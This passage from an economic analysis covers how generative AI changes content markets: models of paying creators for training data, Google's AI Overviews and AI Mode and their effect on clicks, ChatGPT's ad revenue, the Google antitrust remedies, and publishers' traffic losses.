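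Suppose four equally good creators each have a quality of 1, T is 100, e is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3. Leaving out production costs, which are the same either way, one creator earns the following:

| Other creators who share | She withholds | She shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 19.2 |

Each creator earns slightly more by sharing, whatever the others do, so all four share and earn 19.2 each. If none had shared, each would have earned 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the best choice for themselves and all end up worse off. The AI gets a third of the attention, and the platform keeps 70 percent of the resulting revenue, or 23.3.

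With a lower payment, either no creators or all four may end up sharing. At a ρ of 0.2, no one wants to share first, because the first sharer needs more than 0.25. But if three already share, the fourth needs only 0.18 and will share too. When creators differ in size, a small one may share first, which lowers the threshold for the next and can lead others to follow in turn.

Creators can also change their quality, which makes full sharing harder to guarantee. If ρ is 0, nobody shares. If the platform gives away all its AI revenue, everyone does. For values in between, Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that full sharing is stable if, for every creator,

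ρ > m<sub>i</sub> / (m<sub>i</sub> + (1 + e) × total quality of the other creators)

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the quality above which she would certainly lose money. The condition prevents her from gaining by both withholding her work and raising its quality. As the number of creators grows, the others' total quality rises and the required ρ falls towards zero, at least under the cost functions the paper examines. A marketplace with tens of thousands of contributors should therefore be able to get their consent cheaply.

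A platform may still want to pay creators more than the minimum needed for their consent, because higher payments lead them to produce better work, which attracts visitors. In simulations, a platform with a weak AI earned the most by paying little more than that minimum. With a stronger AI, the most profitable payment was well above it, probably because the AI took so much attention that direct traffic gave creators little reason to invest in their work.

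For large platforms the paper offers a simple rule. With the values used in the simulations for how visits and costs grow with quality, it is

ρ = (0.8e − 0.7) / 1.5e

The platform would pay out 38 percent of its AI revenue if e were 3 and 49 percent if e were 10. The rule guarantees only a small part of the maximum profit, about 9 percent when e is 3, though the actual profit could be much higher.

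### How payment can displace more human work

The model by Luo and colleagues adds prices. As described earlier, a platform that doesn't pay for training data has to protect the weaker of its two creators, while one that must pay can let the AI take all of the weaker creator's sales. Luo and colleagues place customers on a line from 0 to 1 according to their tastes, with the weaker creator at 0 and the better one at 1. A customer who buys a human-made picture gains its quality minus its price and minus the customer's distance from the creator. An AI trained on both creators' work matches every customer's taste exactly, so a customer who buys an AI picture gains the AI's quality minus its price.

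The game has four stages:

1. The platform decides whether to add an AI generator and, if so, whether to pay creators for training data.
2. It sets one price for all human-made pictures and another for AI-generated ones.
3. Each creator decides whether to stay, which has a cost. If the platform pays for data, she also decides whether to contribute hers. A creator who leaves takes her pictures and data with her.
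4. Customers buy a human-made picture, an AI-generated one or nothing.

The platform anticipates the later choices when it sets its prices. Luo and colleagues illustrate the model with a better creator of quality 0.7, a weaker one of quality 0.4 and a creators' share of 30 percent. If the AI has no quality of its own before it trains on their work, and staying costs the weaker creator 0.005, their formulas give these results:

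| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of an AI-generated picture | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the better creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy AI-generated pictures | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Customers who buy nothing | 45% | 0% | 0% |
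| Weaker creator's income | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Better creator's income | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Customers' gain | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Platform's profit | 0.106 | 0.429 | 0.389 |

Without a payment on top of sales, the weaker creator earns just enough to cover her cost of staying, and a higher price for human-made pictures would drive her away. Both creators' pictures have the same price, so keeping it low enough for her to stay also protects the better creator's sales.

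When the platform pays creators a share of the AI's revenue, it keeps 70 percent of sales of both AI and human-made pictures, instead of all the AI's revenue, so it has less reason to favour the AI. But the weaker creator now earns 0.076 from the AI's revenue, about 15 times her cost of staying. The platform can therefore raise the price of human-made pictures to 0.625. At that price, only the customers closest to the better creator's style still buy them. The AI's price and quality are the same as before, so all the extra displacement comes from the higher price of human work.

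In this example the platform earns less if it pays creators, so it wouldn't choose to. It would pay only if the creators' costs of staying were about 64 percent higher, because it would then have to keep human-made pictures even cheaper to retain the weaker creator.

The outcome also depends on how good the AI is. If the platform doesn't pay creators for data, a better AI's pictures sell at a higher price, but human-made pictures keep their price and sales. If it does pay, a better AI displaces more human work until it serves every customer. Even with payment, the weaker creator can regain some sales if customers need a lot of effort to get a suitable picture from the AI.

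### What the marketplaces suggest about the models

The two models are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Keinan and Ben-Porat let creators change the quality of their work but leave out prices, so their platform can't steer people to the AI by making human work expensive. Luo and colleagues' platform can set prices this way, but the quality of creators' work is fixed, so higher payments can't improve it. A real platform might pay creators well for good training material while selling less and less of their work to customers.

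The models differ on whether creators end up better off, mainly because they differ in where the AI's revenue comes from. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, only human work attracts visitors, so the AI's audience comes at creators' expense. In Luo and colleagues' example, the AI also sells to the 45 percent of customers who previously bought nothing, and paying creators gives them part of that new revenue. The 82 percent increase in sales at the marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied fits a growing market better, but Shutterstock's falling revenue suggests that much of the growth may be going to generators elsewhere.

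Goldberg and Lam's study doesn't directly test either model. Contributors uploaded the AI images to the marketplace, which charged the same price for them as for photographs and kept the same share. It therefore couldn't displace human work by making it more expensive. Sales of human-made images still fell by 28 percent, which shows that AI competition can displace human work without any payment for data. None of the studies above compared the prices and sales of human-made pictures before and after a marketplace began to pay for training, which would test Luo and colleagues' prediction.

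The prediction also requires payments large enough to keep creators who no longer sell anything. In Luo and colleagues' example, the weaker creator earns seven times as much from training data as she earned from sales before AI. By Kneschke's estimate, a Shutterstock contributor received less than a cent per image, which is too little to make new photographs worth taking. But leaving old pictures on a site costs a photographer almost nothing, so even a tiny payment may be enough to keep them there. Payments are therefore more likely to preserve an archive than to bring in new work, which a generator needs to depict this year's phones and clothes.

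Adobe's bonus depends partly on how many licences a contributor's pictures sell, a feature that neither model includes. A photographer whose sales fell to zero would presumably lose most or all of her bonus. Adobe then couldn't rely on the bonus to keep her supplying data, so it would have more reason to protect her sales. Shutterstock instead pays by the amount of material, which is closer to Luo and colleagues' assumption that displaced creators still get paid. If a marketplace wants contributors to keep taking photographs that people buy, tying payments to sales is probably safer, although the contributors hurt most by AI would get the smallest payments.

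## Google Search: answering questions instead of sending visitors

Adobe and Shutterstock pay contributors small amounts for the pictures that train their image generators. Google has mostly sent websites visitors in return for their content, but its AI-written answers now give people less reason to visit. Google also risks losing searches to ChatGPT.

### Two ways to lose an ad click

Google sells search advertising by auction. When somebody searches for running shoes, advertisers who have bid on those words compete for a few places on the results page. In the usual design, called a generalised second-price auction, an advertiser whose ad gets a click pays just enough to stay ahead of the next bidder. Google also considers how likely people are to click each ad, because an ad that nobody clicks earns it nothing.

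Most searches don't lead to a paid click. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment on an app marketplace that uses the same kind of auction, in which five million people made 26.3 million searches. For every 100 searches, people installed 59 apps from the ordinary results and 1.4 from ads, although some people saw as many as six ads at a time.

Google earns its money from a minority of searches, so the revenue it loses to a rival depends on which searches people take there. Suppose a fifth of searches are about things to buy and produce all the ad revenue. If people take 5 percent of all their searches to a chatbot, Google loses no revenue when those are all homework questions and a quarter of its revenue when they are all about things to buy.

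When someone asks a rival assistant instead of Google, Google loses the search and every ad it could have shown beside the results. If Google answers the question itself, it keeps the search but may lose the click, because a shopper has less reason to open a shop's website or a review.

### How Google writes an answer

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. These short summaries usually appear above the search results. Google's software first determines whether a query should get one. It then retrieves relevant pages from Google's index of the web, and a version of the Gemini language model writes a summary from them, with links to some of the sources.

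AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2025 and to many other countries that August. It splits a complicated question into several narrower searches, runs them at the same time and combines the results into a longer answer. The user can then ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode, so that asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview leads straight into AI Mode, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

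The links to sources in AI Overviews are easy to miss. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that in the spring of 2025, an AI Overview highlighted at most three sources on a desktop computer, and on a phone it might show none until the user tapped "Show more". They also found that AI Overviews were more likely to appear for longer queries, queries that began with a question word, and queries that contained both a noun and a verb.

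Google may not have to write a new answer for every search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit that used trending queries, notes that Google may have stored the answers to some of them. Answering a popular question would then take less computing than answering a long and unusual one, which would still need a new answer.

Google can show ads above, below or inside an AI Overview, and it has begun to place them in AI Mode. Advertisers still pay for clicks. Kanchwala writes in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. A long query gives Google more information about what the person wants, so a click could be worth more to an advertiser. But if the answer already compares six pairs of shoes, the person may not need to click until they are ready to buy.

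### What AI Overviews do to clicks

The Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1 percent of visits. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting a page with an AI Overview (26 percent of visits) than after visiting one without (16 percent).

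These differences don't prove that AI Overviews caused people to click less, because Google shows the overviews for particular kinds of question. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked anyway. Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that included each person's habits and the length and wording of the query. For the simplest queries, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared, though the gap narrowed for longer queries. The researchers had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview. Some results had probably changed by then, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

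An experiment can separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effect of the kind of question people ask. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for the control group. For a second group, it removed AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 percent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode for every search.

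The table compares the first two groups, who made about 70,000 searches between them.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that would produce an AI Overview (42%)** | | |
| Unpaid clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Other searches (58%)** | | |
| Unpaid clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
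| Ad clicks per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38 percent when they appeared. The extension changed nothing on pages without AI Overviews, and the two groups clicked about equally often on those pages, so the groups seem to have been similar. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revised the reduction to 39.8 percent and reported that links inside AI Overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks.

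Almost the whole effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. Hiding the ones at the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, with the largest gains for the first three results. Hiding those lower on the page made no difference. This doesn't prove that moving AI Overviews down the page would restore the clicks, because Google may put them lower for different kinds of questions.

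Ad clicks matter most for Google's own business. Hiding AI Overviews didn't measurably change them, but they are so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Searches that would produce an AI Overview made up 42 percent of the total but only about a quarter of the ad clicks, so people clicked on ads less than half as often in them as in other searches. Google was mostly answering questions that had never earned it much money, so the websites bore most of the loss.

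The effect of AI Overviews on Google's overall traffic depends on how often they appear. Based on the experiment's figures, they reduce clicks across all searches, with or without an AI Overview, by about 16 percent. If they appeared in only 20 percent of searches, the reduction would be about 7 percent. The participants came from a paid research panel and used desktop computers, so their searches and habits may differ from those of people on phones.

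### Two-thirds of searches without a click

A broader count that includes phones is SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), which uses browsing data from the research firm Similarweb. It reports that 68 percent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click, compared with 60.5 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure came from a different company's panel, and SparkToro calls its long-term chart "a bit of apples and oranges". SparkToro sells audience research software, and its founder has written a book about marketing without clicks.

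The increase doesn't necessarily mean websites lost visitors at the same rate. SparkToro counts a search as having no click if the person searches again, and the share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the total increase. Suppose someone used to find a recipe with one search and one click, and now makes two searches before clicking. Half of their searches now have no click, up from none, but the recipe site gets as many visits as before.

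The figures also exclude Google's own phone app, where SparkToro expects clicks to be even rarer. Among more than 75,000 websites that give their data to the software company Ahrefs, the share of traffic that came from Google fell by about 22 percent between June 2025 and May 2026. The drop could partly reflect growth in visits from elsewhere, but these sites did become less reliant on Google.

### Google's claims about total clicks and quality

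Google disputes the idea that it has stopped sending people to websites. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that the total number of unpaid clicks had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She also said that the average quality of clicks had improved, meaning that fewer people quickly clicked back. She criticised outside reports of dramatic declines for relying on flawed methods or isolated examples, but published no figures.

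Her claim about total clicks can be true even if each search produces fewer, because, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, growth in the number of searches could make up for the difference. By the experiment's figures, searches would have to grow by about 18 percent to offset the effect of AI Overviews. People in the experiment did not search more when they saw AI Overviews. But two weeks may be too short for a habit to form, and Google's total includes new users and new countries.

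The experiment gives more direct evidence against the claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how quickly people left the websites they clicked on or how long they stayed. Average click quality may still have risen for other reasons, such as a change in what people search for, but AI Overviews don't appear to be responsible.

In July 2026 another Google executive, Nick Fox, said that AI features in Search sent billions of clicks to websites every week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) noted that nobody outside Google could check this. Google also says it sends billions of clicks a day in total, but "billions" is too vague to show what share comes from AI features. If the weekly and daily figures were both two billion, for example, the share would be one seventh.

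On December 1, 2026, Google's free Search Console tool began showing website owners how many clicks their sites receive from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Google said that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The click-through rate is the fraction of appearances that lead to a click.

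This claim is weak even if it is right, because it implies that the other half do the same or worse. It also gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked several websites and found that most had a lower click-through rate in the AI features. All of them appeared there more often than in an earlier period, but the click-through rate fell for most. He warned that his sites weren't a representative sample and that the reports can't show how many visits AI has displaced, because they don't record a lost click when someone reads the answer and leaves.

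Some sites gain from the change. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary discussions on Reddit with adult ones, which Google's AI features don't cite, and finds that AI Overviews increased activity. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds the opposite for Wikipedia and suggests that Reddit's position is unusual. This may be because a summary can fully state a fact from an encyclopedia, while people may want to read for themselves about others' experiences with a product such as a mattress. In *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Reid made a similar distinction in November 2026 between websites that AI can easily replace and those it can't.

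### Are people searching less?

The best-known evidence that Google is losing searches is the testimony of Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, in the US government's case against Google. In May 2025 he testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, which he attributed to people using AI instead. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 7 percent that day. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

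Both statements could be true, because people who stop searching in Safari may use Google's app on the same iPhone. Cue also had a reason to emphasise competition from AI. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be Safari's default search engine, and the court was considering whether to ban such payments. Evidence that Google faced strong new rivals made a ban look less necessary. The fall was probably real, because Cue was testifying under oath about a figure Apple could measure, but a single month in one browser is weak evidence about search as a whole.

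Research on individual users also suggests that chatbots replace some searches. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites a finding by Padilla and colleagues that people used traditional search less and visited smaller websites less after they started using a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review likewise describes research in which chatbot adoption led to fewer web searches.

Google still reported an all-time high in searches for the first quarter of 2026, and Pichai said growth was even faster in the autumn. People who adopt chatbots may be searching less than they otherwise would while others search more. The totals also depend on what counts as a query. A person who once typed a single search and read two articles may now ask AI Mode a question and four follow-ups. If Google counts each of these as a query, that person's count rises fivefold even though they are looking for the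 same information.

AI Mode's user count also makes it look more heavily used than it is. It had over 1 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026), yet SparkToro found that only 0.34 percent of American searches led to AI Mode between January and April. The two figures are compatible. If the same share applied to all of the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year, AI Mode would get about 1.4 billion a month, or little more than one per user. Google said that AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter, so the share has presumably grown considerably since April.

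### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI earned no advertising revenue from ChatGPT until 2026, when it began to show ads on the free tier. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising business had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion (revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year) in less than 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers.

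ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers spend unusually heavily during the holidays, so the $2 billion figure better reflects the size of the business. At that rate, OpenAI was earning about $2 a year from ads for each of its more than 1 billion weekly users.

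Google's search advertising business is still far larger than ChatGPT's ad business. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Google's search revenue is about $253 billion a year, over 100 times ChatGPT's $2 billion run rate before the holidays. Google's quarterly search revenue had grown by $6.8 billion in the previous twelve months, compared with the $0.5 billion a quarter that ChatGPT's ads bring in at that run rate.

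Fast growth from a small base also doesn't show that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn, a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads. Companies often try a new advertising service with money set aside for experiments, and they will spend more only if it brings in customers. In ChatGPT's favour, many people use it for decisions that involve spending money. OpenAI's examples include choosing business software and planning a renovation, and Google's advertisers pay most to appear beside questions like these.

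### What default payments buy

Many people use Google because it is the default search engine on their phone or browser. Google pays Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to keep it there. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, according to evidence at the government's trial. Apple received about $20 billion in 2022, which was 36 percent of Google's revenue from search ads in Safari.

This seems a high price for a setting that anyone can change, but a simple calculation explains it. Let R be the revenue from Safari searches and d the fraction of them that Google would lose if another search engine became the default. If Google pays, it keeps 0.64R. If it doesn't, it keeps (1 − d)R. Paying is therefore worthwhile if

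d > 0.36

Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there. With a 60 percent loss, it would keep 40 cents of each dollar those searches now bring in, instead of 64.

Being the default search engine in Safari doesn't help Google reach people who open the ChatGPT app instead. Google's payment to Apple falls automatically when people switch, because it is a percentage of revenue, but it also protects Google less. An AI assistant can be a default too, for example by opening when somebody presses a button on a phone. Google could try to secure that position for Gemini by paying for it.

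### The US ruling and the appeals

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through its default contracts. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban payments for default placement. He refused both requests in his September 2025 remedies ruling, and expressed concern that a ban on payments would hurt the phone and browser companies that rely on them.

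He did ban exclusive contracts, so Google can pay a phone maker to feature its search engine but can't require the phone maker to leave out rivals. The ban covers the Gemini app as well as Search and Chrome. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on how people use its results with qualified competitors. That December he limited default contracts to one year, so rivals can compete for each default annually.

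In his decision, Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, and he took this as a reason not to intervene too heavily in a changing market. He also found that chatbots had not yet replaced search engines, and he extended his restrictions to Gemini so that Google couldn't use the same methods to dominate AI assistants.

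Critics think he gave too much weight to the prospect of competition. In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising software business, over which it had also lost a monopoly case. Vaheesan (2026) argued in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges had found Google guilty and then left it with the "competitive weapons" it had used. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

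The appeals have not changed Mehta's order so far. The government wants the appeals court to keep the monopoly finding but end Google's sharing of ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case argue that without a ban on paying for default status, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that it won its position by competing on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

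Google and the Justice Department are also arguing about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that officials were demanding more than the judge had intended. Delay favours Google because a rival that needs Google's search data now will have less use for it in three years.

### Is Google being displaced?

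Google's search revenue is the strongest evidence that the company is adapting successfully. It grew by 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*), 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17 percent in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). If assistants were taking many of the searches that advertisers care about, this growth should have stopped.

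Growth then slowed to 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 percent after the results, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) linked the fall to the difficulty of making money from AI search. But profit was also well below expectations. Xinhua attributed the decline in profit largely to losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies, which are unrelated to search.

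The slowdown in search came mainly from clicks. Rijo reported that paid clicks rose by 11 percent over the first nine months of the year but by only 8 percent in the third quarter, which implies growth of 12 or 13 percent in the first half. Google hasn't published how fast queries grew. If they grew by more than 8 percent, each query produced fewer paid clicks than a year before, as one would expect if AI answers satisfied people who might otherwise have clicked on an ad.

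*Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave lower revenue from AI Mode as one reason for the slowdown. This seems unlikely to explain all of it. If AI Mode's share of searches doubled twice after SparkToro measured it, it would have been about 1.4 percent by the third quarter. Even if those searches earned nothing, they would have reduced revenue by only about 1.4 percent, assuming they would otherwise have earned as much as the average search, whereas growth fell by five percentage points. Either AI Mode was used much more than this estimate suggests, or the searches that moved to it were unusually valuable, or most of the slowdown had other causes.

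Whether AI Mode helps or hurts Google depends on how many of its queries are new. Let k be what a query in AI Mode earns as a fraction of an ordinary search, and let c be the fraction of AI Mode queries that replace an ordinary search. Each AI Mode query then adds k and costs c, so Google gains revenue if

k > c

Suppose k is 0.4, meaning an AI Mode query is worth 40% as much to Google as an ordinary search. If 30 of every 100 AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, Google gains the equivalent of 10 extra searches. If 60 do, it loses the equivalent of 20. Connecting AI Mode to the ordinary results page probably raised c, the share of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary searches, because it made AI Mode a natural next step for people who were already searching. Google can raise k by showing more ads or better ones, and it has far more advertisers than OpenAI does.

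Google could still be better off with AI Mode even if it loses on this measure. If someone would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, Google loses no search revenue by answering them in AI Mode, however little the answer earns. AI Mode is then a defensive way to keep users. The same motive helps explain why Google keeps AI Overviews even though people in the experiment were just as satisfied without them. Users may not miss the overviews for two weeks, but Google has to consider whether they will take difficult questions elsewhere next year.

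Many participants in the experiment who had to use AI Mode for every search dropped out or installed another extension to get the ordinary results back, which supports Reid's view, quoted by Schwartz, that people want "AI and the web". Those who kept using AI Mode clicked through to websites even less than people who saw AI Overviews. But the participants who stayed may already have been the keenest on AI, so their behaviour isn't a reliable measure of how AI Mode would affect everyone else.

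Evidence up to the autumn of 2026 suggests that Google has coped with the change better than the sites it links to. It has kept its users, its queries and most of its growth, while sending those sites fewer visits per search. The argument that assistants are displacing Google is based on one month of Safari searches, studies of people who adopted chatbots early, and an advertising business less than a hundredth of the size of Google's. Google is most vulnerable in commercial searches, such as which mortgage to take, because it needs the advertising revenue from them in a way it doesn't for questions about the moon's phases. ChatGPT's ads, which are less than a year old, compete directly for those commercial searches.

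## Publishers, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia: sites that live on search visitors

Google's AI answers send websites fewer visitors, and how much that hurts a site depends on its platform dependence, which is how much it would lose if one platform stopped sending it traffic. If search supplies a fraction s of a site's page views and search visits fall by a fraction d, the site loses

s × d

of its page views, unless readers arrive some other way. When search visits fall by 40 percent, a site that gets a tenth of its page views from search loses 4 percent of them. A site that gets four-fifths of them from search loses 32 percent.

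### How much of a news site's audience comes from Google

Search engines supplied 12 percent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, according to Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). The share is higher when measured by visits. Similarweb estimated that Google search generated 35.5 percent of the New York Times' traffic, down from 44 percent three years earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

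The gap exists partly because people who come from Google often read one page and leave. Suppose 35 of a site's 100 visitors come from Google and read one page each, while the other 65 read four each. Google then supplies 35 percent of the visits but only 35 of the 295 page views, or about 12 percent. Page views matter more for advertising, and visits matter more for finding new subscribers.

Publishers in some regions rely on search far more than those in others. PPC Land reported that search's share of page views in Africa rose from 41 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while it fell by five percentage points in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America.

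Search's share of referrals can also hide changes in the number of visitors. Search supplied 15.5 percent of referrals to 565 American and British news sites in January 2019 and 19 percent in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. That measure includes Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in Google's phone apps that people see without searching, so the rise doesn't show that AI Overviews did no damage to search traffic in their first year. Discover now supplies about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations, according to PPC Land. A publisher can therefore lose most of its search visitors and still depend heavily on Google.

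### How far visits have fallen

Google search traffic to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, and Discover traffic by 21 percent, according to *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). The comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, when people read more news than usual. Search traffic was down only 21 percent since May 2023, which implies that it had risen by about 18 percent before it fell, and that part of the drop reversed that earlier rise.

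Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a decline as in the previous year, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If the earlier decline was 20 percent, these publishers now get slightly less than half the search visitors they had in July 2024. Publishers had expected a much slower fall. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders from 51 countries, who predicted a 43 percent drop over three years.

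AI Overviews probably explain less than half of the 40 percent. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implied that the summaries reduce clicks across all searches by about 16 percent, and many of them were already appearing in July 2025. The rest could come from people asking chatbots, changes in how Google ranks pages or a quieter news year. News sites may also lose a larger share of clicks than the average website in the experiment.

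Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI isn't the root cause of publishers' traffic losses, because fewer people were typing in publishers' addresses or searching for them by name long before. In Chartbeat's data for the past year, however, direct visits grew, while visits from search, clicks between pages of the same site and visits from links shared in private messages all fell, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. Clarkson-Bennett's argument does fit some older losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 percent of its staff, UCLA Anderson Review reported. Google launched AI Overviews only in the last of those three years.

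Large American news sites have not replaced their lost search visitors with visitors from elsewhere. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts a 30 percent fall in total visits to the top sites between November 2024 and August 2026. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the trade publication Press Gazette found a 37 percent drop across the 50 largest sites between July 2024 and July 2026. Press Gazette chose the sites by their current size, which leaves out any that shrank enough to drop off the list, so the leading sites of 2024 may have lost more. CNN's monthly search visits fell from 124.4 million to 48.4 million. AI chatbots supplied only 0.4 percent of visits to the 50 sites.

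### Small sites and answerable questions

Small publishers have lost the most. The table's second column gives Chartbeat's figures for the two years to early 2026, as reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The last two columns apply the formula above to two hypothetical levels of dependence.

| Average daily page views | Fall in search referrals | Total loss if search supplied 15% | Total loss if search supplied 50% |
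|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 9% | 30% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| Over 100,000 | 22% | 3% | 11% |

A well-known newspaper has an app, newsletters and readers who type in its name. A small site about hiking boots may have none of these, so it probably loses a larger share of its search visitors and has fewer other visitors to rely on. The stability of large publishers helps explain why total page views across Chartbeat's network fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, a decline Axios considered normal for a year without a major election.

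A site's subject also affects how many visitors it loses, because some pages exist mainly to answer a question. McPhee (2026) reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that long AI summaries for health searches were taking visitors from charities. A description of a disease's symptoms is easy to summarise, whereas an investigation or a match report loses more when summarised. However, chatbots send more page views per article to practical sites, such as those with gardening tips, than to news sites, though the numbers are very low.

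Publishers' own figures need careful reading. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent, but that is a maximum and doesn't show the change for an average search. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a study of eight British publishing groups and 10.8 billion page views, which the UK's Association of Online Publishers commissioned. Google search referrals fell by 7.1 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast that traffic will halve assumes the same fall every quarter until late 2027, and a single change from winter to spring is little evidence for that. The forecast may still have been too cautious, because four such quarters would reduce traffic by 26 percent, while Chartbeat measured a 40 percent fall in the year to July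 2026, though for a different group of publishers.

### Chegg: when the product is the answer

Chegg sells students subscriptions to homework help, including a large collection of worked solutions. Students often found the site by typing a homework question into Google. Chegg's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $63.3 million, down 48 percent from a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a Chinese article on struggling AI applications.

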